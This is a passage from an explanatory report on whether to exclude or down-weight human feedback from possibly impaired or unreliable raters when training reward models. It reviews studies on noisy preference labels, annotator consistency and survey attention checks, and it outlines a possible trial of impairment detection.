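Filters that flag surprising answers can also work less well when mistakes cluster. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots on comparisons of their movements and reversed between 10% and 40% of the answers. They used RIME, a method that discards or reverses answers that contradict the reward model's predictions. With 30% of answers reversed, a simulated cheetah earned an average return of 473 when the reversed answers were chosen at random, but only 182 when they were on the pairs that the reward model was least able to separate.

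The pattern did not hold for a simulated walker, which did better with errors on close pairs than with random errors at the same rate. Results also varied widely between runs. In most settings RIME was not the best of the four methods Li and colleagues compared, even though it was the only one designed to remove errors.

In another of their experiments, a small AI model compared images of a pole balancing on a cart and got 46% of the comparisons wrong. The system still learned the task fairly well, because most of the mistakes were on nearly identical images. It failed completely when the same share of errors was spread at random. If alcohol mainly affects close comparisons, the mistakes it causes may do less harm than their number suggests.

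### When each method gives the better reward model

When errors in the feedback are rare and random, keeping all of it works almost as well as the best weighting, and exclusion works worse. Corrected soft weights become more useful as the detector's scores better separate strong suspicions from weak ones. Hard exclusion does better when impaired people share a bias, false alarms are spread evenly and the dataset is large. It can also do better when false alarms are uneven if the bias is large enough, as in the late-night example. A mixture likelihood can outperform both soft weights and hard exclusion, but only if the developer has good evidence about how impaired people choose.

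When impaired people share a bias and false alarms are uneven, the error in the learned average depends on the direction of the bias. The table uses the earlier example of the group that prefers a response 70% of the time, where the correct sober average is 54%. It shows the error if impaired people choose that response 15 percentage points more or less often than the sober average.

| Error in percentage points | Keep everything | Weights of 0.83 and 1.00 | Hard exclusion |
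|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired people choose it more often | +0.57 | +0.34 | −1.04 |
| Impaired people choose it less often | −0.57 | −0.65 | −1.13 |

In the top row, impaired people raise the average and the loss of the group's feedback lowers it, so the two errors partly cancel. A weight of about 0.6 on flagged comparisons would make the average correct. That weight is unrelated to the 17% probability that a flagged person is impaired, and it would be wrong for the next pair of responses. In the bottom row, both errors shift the average in the same direction, and any discount makes it less accurate. To correct it, the developer would have to give flagged people nearly three times the usual weight.

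## Studies that excluded or down-weighted unreliable people

Researchers have tried both excluding and down-weighting unreliable people's feedback, using real and simulated judgements. They decided what to discount based on inconsistency, disagreement, carelessness or bias, and did not check whether anyone was drunk or short of sleep.

### Removing the least consistent annotators

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined how removing inconsistent annotators changes judgements of harm. It used *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset of 150 prompts to AI systems, each rated for harm by 100 people on a scale from 0 to 100.

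The researchers sorted the prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm. For each person, they compared the variation in ratings within each theme with the variation in a random set of that person's ratings. They then repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took the majority verdict, using 50 as the threshold for harm.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but their appendix suggests the figure is 11.3%. Removing the less consistent half of the annotators changed 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%), and removing the more consistent half changed 11 (7.3%). The reported 18.6% is the sum of these percentages, so it seems to combine two separate tests.

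Some of those verdicts might have changed no matter who was removed. *PluriHarms* deliberately favours prompts that people disagree about. If 52 of 100 people think a prompt is harmful, deleting 50 people at random will reverse the majority more than a quarter of the time. The effect of inconsistency is therefore only the change beyond what random deletion would cause.

The more consistent half also gave harm ratings that averaged 13.2 points higher, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

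The stricter judgements aren't necessarily more accurate. Strict people may look consistent because someone who rates every prompt in a theme near 100, the top of the scale, has little room to vary. The measure also counts all variation within a theme as inconsistency, even though one question about privacy can be much more harmful than another.

The researchers fitted a statistical model to 97 annotators and found that age, gender, education, politics and psychological measures each had at most a small effect on inconsistency. Differences between themes accounted for about half of the remaining variation, and differences between people for only about 11%. A developer who excluded people for inconsistency might therefore be excluding them mostly because of the themes they had rated.

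More direct checks also found a lot of inconsistency. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot conversations, one annotator scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In *PluriHarms*, when the same person rated two differently worded versions of a prompt, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. Ghafouri and colleagues found such inconsistencies even among annotators who passed attention checks. A detector that treated inconsistency as a sign of drinking would probably flag many sober people.

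Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. That may be enough to identify a generally unreliable annotator, but not to detect a short period of impairment. If an annotator judged 2,000 items, 3.8% of them while intoxicated, a 5% repeat rate would produce only about four repeated items from those periods.

The study leaves open whether filtering or weighting people by consistency would improve a reward model.

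### A lower rationality parameter for biased answers

Horter and colleagues did train reward models. They used the method described earlier, in which a language model checks for signs of cognitive bias and lowers β for suspect choices. Their larger experiment used about 29,000 test cases covering 29 biases. They simulated human feedback by marking the biased answer as preferred in a set proportion of comparisons, so the errors were systematic rather than random.

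The table shows how often the final language model gave the correct answer. Before this training, it was correct 42.4% of the time.

| Biased choices for each correct choice | β fixed at 1 | β lowered for suspect choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

When biased choices outnumbered correct ones three to one, fixing β at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 also left the model almost always wrong. This is unsurprising, since a β shared by every comparison mainly changes the scale of the rewards.

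The experiment is good evidence that down-weighting can overcome a systematic error when the detector can recognise it. The detector could identify the gambler's fallacy, for example, from the text of the chosen answer. But a drunk person's click on the worse response looks the same as a sober person's. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the biases that the detector consistently got backwards, and reversed its scores for those.

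The benefit depended heavily on the detector's accuracy. Compared with using a fixed β, the share of correct answers rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases the detector recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four it recognised less than 55% of the time.

The model trained with a fixed β was correct less than 2% of the time, so a detector close to guessing had almost no room to make the results worse. Horter and colleagues find it encouraging that it did not, but a poor detector could do much more damage to data in which most labels are correct.

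### Reliability estimated from real judgements

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, let β depend on a rater's background. Their algorithm alternates between improving the reward model and improving the formula for β, holding one fixed while it updates the other. They applied it to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM's 1,500 participants, without adding artificial errors.

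The fitted β was higher for older age groups and for people who were somewhat familiar with language models. It was slightly lower for people who were unsure whether they had used one directly. These differences seem to conflict with the finding that traits barely predict inconsistency.

Part of the explanation may be that the two studies measured different things. Liu, Lu and Sun model everyone as sharing one reward function, so someone with unusual but perfectly stable tastes would get a low β. They also calculated their confidence intervals as if all the comparisons were independent, although each participant supplied about 28 on average, so the intervals are probably too narrow.

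An effect can also be real but too small to identify unreliable people. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, tested whether six traits predicted how PRISM participants used the rating scale. Only gender had a statistically significant effect after correction for multiple tests, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in how high people's ratings tended to be. Developers should probably not substitute a person's background for evidence about that person's own judgements.

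A developer could add an impairment detector's flag to the characteristics that determine β, and the data would then set the size of the discount. In the running example, 17% of flagged comparisons come from impaired people. If those people choose at random, the fitted β for flagged comparisons would be about 0.8 for responses one unit of reward apart. This discount is mild and would not correct a bias that impaired people share.

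*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong et al., 2026) estimated each annotator's reliability from disagreement between annotators. The method starts with a guess at the correct answer to each comparison and estimates how often each annotator gives that answer. It then revises the guesses, giving more weight to annotators who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

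The method also gives each comparison a weight that rises with agreement among reliable annotators. Under the published formula, the weight is always between 0.5 and 1, so even a completely disputed comparison keeps at least half its influence. With the formula's scale set to 1, a three-to-two vote among equally reliable annotators would get a weight of 0.51 and a unanimous vote 0.88.

The researchers used these weights in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. One of their datasets contained 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, with real disagreement and no artificial errors. They also tried a simple form of hard exclusion, deleting the comparisons that annotators were least confident about.

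The table shows how often the trained model's responses beat those of an older GPT-4 model on two automated tests. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are adjusted for response length.

| Training method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Delete the least confident comparisons | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Agreement weights only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Reliability estimates only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
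| Reliability estimates and agreement weights | 38.3% | 46.6% |

The full method did better than deletion, but it also dropped the comparisons it classified as ties, which made up 29% of the total, compared with 12% under a simple vote. Most of the improvement came from the reliability estimates, which determine both the preferred responses and the ties. The weights helped only when combined with those estimates. With a different base model, the method lowered the Arena-Hard score from 78.2% to 77.1%.

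The reliability scores would be a poor way to identify people who are occasionally drunk. Suppose an annotator is right 65% of the time when sober but guesses between the three possible labels (A, B or a tie) in the 3.8% of judgements they make while drunk. Their overall reliability would fall only from 0.65 to about 0.64. A developer would need to score each session separately, but a single session might contain too little data to do so. Huang and colleagues found that the lowest scores belonged mainly to people who had labelled very few items.

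Raj's method partly compensates for sparse data by estimating how each person converts quality into a rating, then pulling that estimate towards the average for all raters. The pull is strongest for people whose ratings give the least precise estimate. On PRISM, the method reduced the error in predicting people's ratings by 8.58% compared with using one conversion for everyone.

This correction could help with a rater who scores everything higher after a drink, without deleting any of their feedback. It stretches or shifts a person's scale but almost never changes the order of responses, and the accuracy of predicted preferences stayed at 68.3%, so it would not help with a rater who starts to prefer the wrong response.

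### Training with artificially reversed labels

In other studies, researchers reverse some of the labels in existing data. Because they know which labels they changed, they can check whether a method discounts the right ones.

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* reversed labels at random in two datasets, one of summaries and one of dialogues. Its method needs no trusted labels. It translates each prompt into Chinese and back into English, then adjusts each label's weight so that the language model's preferences stay the same for the reworded prompt. The table shows the average weights, and the last column shows the share of the total weight that remained on reversed labels, calculated from those averages.

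| Data | Labels reversed | Weight on unreversed labels | Weight on reversed labels | Reversed labels' share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 20% | 0.72 | 0.33 | 10% |
| Summaries | 30% | 0.69 | 0.39 | 20% |
| Summaries | 40% | 0.56 | 0.41 | 33% |
| Dialogues | 20% | 0.54 | 0.39 | 15% |
| Dialogues | 30% | 0.54 | 0.40 | 24% |
| Dialogues | 40% | 0.519 | 0.498 | 39% |

When 40% of the dialogue labels were reversed, the reversed labels received nearly the same weights as the others. The trained model still beat standard DPO in 40.6% of comparisons and lost about 17%, with the rest tied. But two other methods that adjust the training loss for noise did almost as well, so the advantage over standard DPO probably did not come from identifying the reversed labels.

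The original dialogue labels may also contain many mistakes. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran error-detection software on a public collection of the same kind of data and flagged 39% of the labels as possibly wrong. If many of these flags are correct, randomly reversing labels would sometimes have corrected them, making the two groups harder to separate.

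Pan and colleagues also compared loss correction with sample selection. Loss correction keeps all the data, estimates how often labels are wrong, and adjusts the training formula to compensate. Sample selection leaves out examples that look untrustworthy. They reversed labels in three datasets and trained reward models to score single responses. The table gives the mean squared error on unaltered test data, so lower is better.

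| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| Best loss correction | 0.070 | 0.112 | 0.065 |
| Best earlier heuristic, mostly sample selection | 0.066 | 0.108 | 0.062 |
| Pan and colleagues' selection method | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

Selection performed best, but the choice of method within each family mattered more than the choice of family. On every dataset, the worst earlier heuristic did worse than the best loss correction. Pan and colleagues also used some of the reward models to train language models. On one safety test, the score rose from 0.727 without correction to 0.730 with loss correction and 0.745 with their selection method.

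Their method excludes labels that disagree with the reward model's scores for similar responses. It worked best when the share it excluded was close to the share of wrong labels. If 3.8% of comparisons came from people choosing at random, about half of their choices would be wrong, so it would ideally exclude about 2% of the data. The impairment detector in the running example would exclude 20.6%. Excluding labels that seem wrong can therefore discard much less good data than excluding people who seem drunk, although it may also remove genuine but unusual preferences.

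These experiments used far higher error rates than intoxication is likely to cause. Reversing 20% of labels does as much damage as having 40% of people choose at random. The running example has 2% wrong labels, a tenth of the lowest rate in the table of weights.

Random reversals are also easier to overcome than a bias that impaired people share. If 73% of people prefer response A and a developer reverses 40% of the labels at random, about 55% of the labels still favor A. Random reversals leave the correct pattern in the data, but a shared bias adds another pattern that a reward model can learn. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may struggle when errors look like systematic preferences.

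### Survey respondents who fail attention checks

Survey researchers have long experience of hard exclusion. They often delete the answers of people who fail attention checks.

Berinsky, Margolis and Sances (2014) found in *Separating the Shirkers from the Workers?* that attention checks identify inattentive people and reduce noise. However, passing was correlated with politically relevant characteristics, so excluding people who failed made the sample less representative of the public. They recommend using several checks and reporting results for different levels of attention, rather than deleting everyone who fails a single question.

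*Paying Attention to Inattentive Survey Respondents* (Alvarez, Atkeson and colleagues, 2019) found that ignoring inattention gave a biased picture of political attitudes and behaviour. Inattentive people answered faster and less consistently. Inattention was also more common among young and less educated people, so a researcher has to choose between keeping answers that may not reflect what people think and underrepresenting those groups.

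The case for exclusion is strongest when people have not read the questions at all. In one test of screening methods, 94 people completed the same questionnaire carefully, at random and with software that filled it in. The researchers flagged any questionnaire with at least two of five warning signs, such as a page submitted faster than a person could read it. This rule flagged all the automated questionnaires and 99% of the random ones, but only 2% of the careful ones.

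The same rule flagged 14% of 1,032 workers on Mechanical Turk. If its error rates were the same there as in the test, about 87% of those flags would be correct. That share is far higher than for the drunkenness detector because carelessness is more common and the rule raised very few false alarms in the test. But the test's 2% false alarm rate is based on only about two wrongly flagged people. With so small a sample, the true rate could be 7%, in which case just over half of the flags would be correct.

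Leaving the flagged answers in could hide a real effect. In a simulation, two groups differed by one point per question, but only in the answers that had passed the screening. Including the flagged answers reduced the measured effect by 0.34 standard deviations. When there was no real difference between the groups, including the flagged answers changed the result little.

Reading speed alone would have flagged more than half of the workers, so it was important to use several warning signs. Even a good test of carelessness may miss intoxication, because workers who had recently used alcohol or other drugs passed quality checks about as often as other workers.

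Experimenters often exclude people who fail an attention check given after the treatment. This can create a false result, because the treatment may affect who fails. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019) showed in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check* that the bias can be serious.

Suppose half the people in an experiment are patient and rate a chatbot 60 out of 100, while the other half are impatient and rate it 40. The experimenter randomly assigns them to short or long replies, which have no effect on the ratings, so the true average is 50 for both lengths. If 10% of both patient and impatient people fail an attention check after short replies, the average among those who pass is still 50. But if half of the impatient people and 10% of the patient people fail after long replies, the average among those who pass rises to about 53. The experimenter would wrongly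 conclude that people prefer long replies.

An AI developer could make the same mistake by measuring impairment while people read and judge responses. A long or upsetting response might slow people down or make their typing erratic, and the detector would then delete more feedback on that kind of response. Measuring a person's state before showing them the responses would avoid this problem.

### A direct trial of impairment detection

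No published trial appears to have measured raters' states, run an imperfect detector on the same raters, and compared the reward models trained after exclusion and after down-weighting. Such a trial would need breath tests or sleep records as well as the detector's scores. It should also include a reward model trained on all the feedback and another trained after deleting, at random, as many comparisons as exclusion removed. Sober, rested people could then judge the responses that each reward model preferred.

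Testing this only on naturally occurring feedback would require a lot of data. In the earlier example, a 15-point bias among impaired people moved the overall average by only 0.57 percentage points. Detecting a difference that small between two datasets would take about 120,000 independent comparisons in each.

Detecting the 15-point difference would take only about 170 drunk people and 170 sober people, each judging one pair of responses. That is about the size of Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues' experiment on alcohol and moral judgement. A laboratory could collect many comparisons from both groups, then mix them so that drunk people supplied 1%, 4% or 13% of the training data. The sober group would need to include tired people, second-language writers and people with tremors to test false alarms properly.
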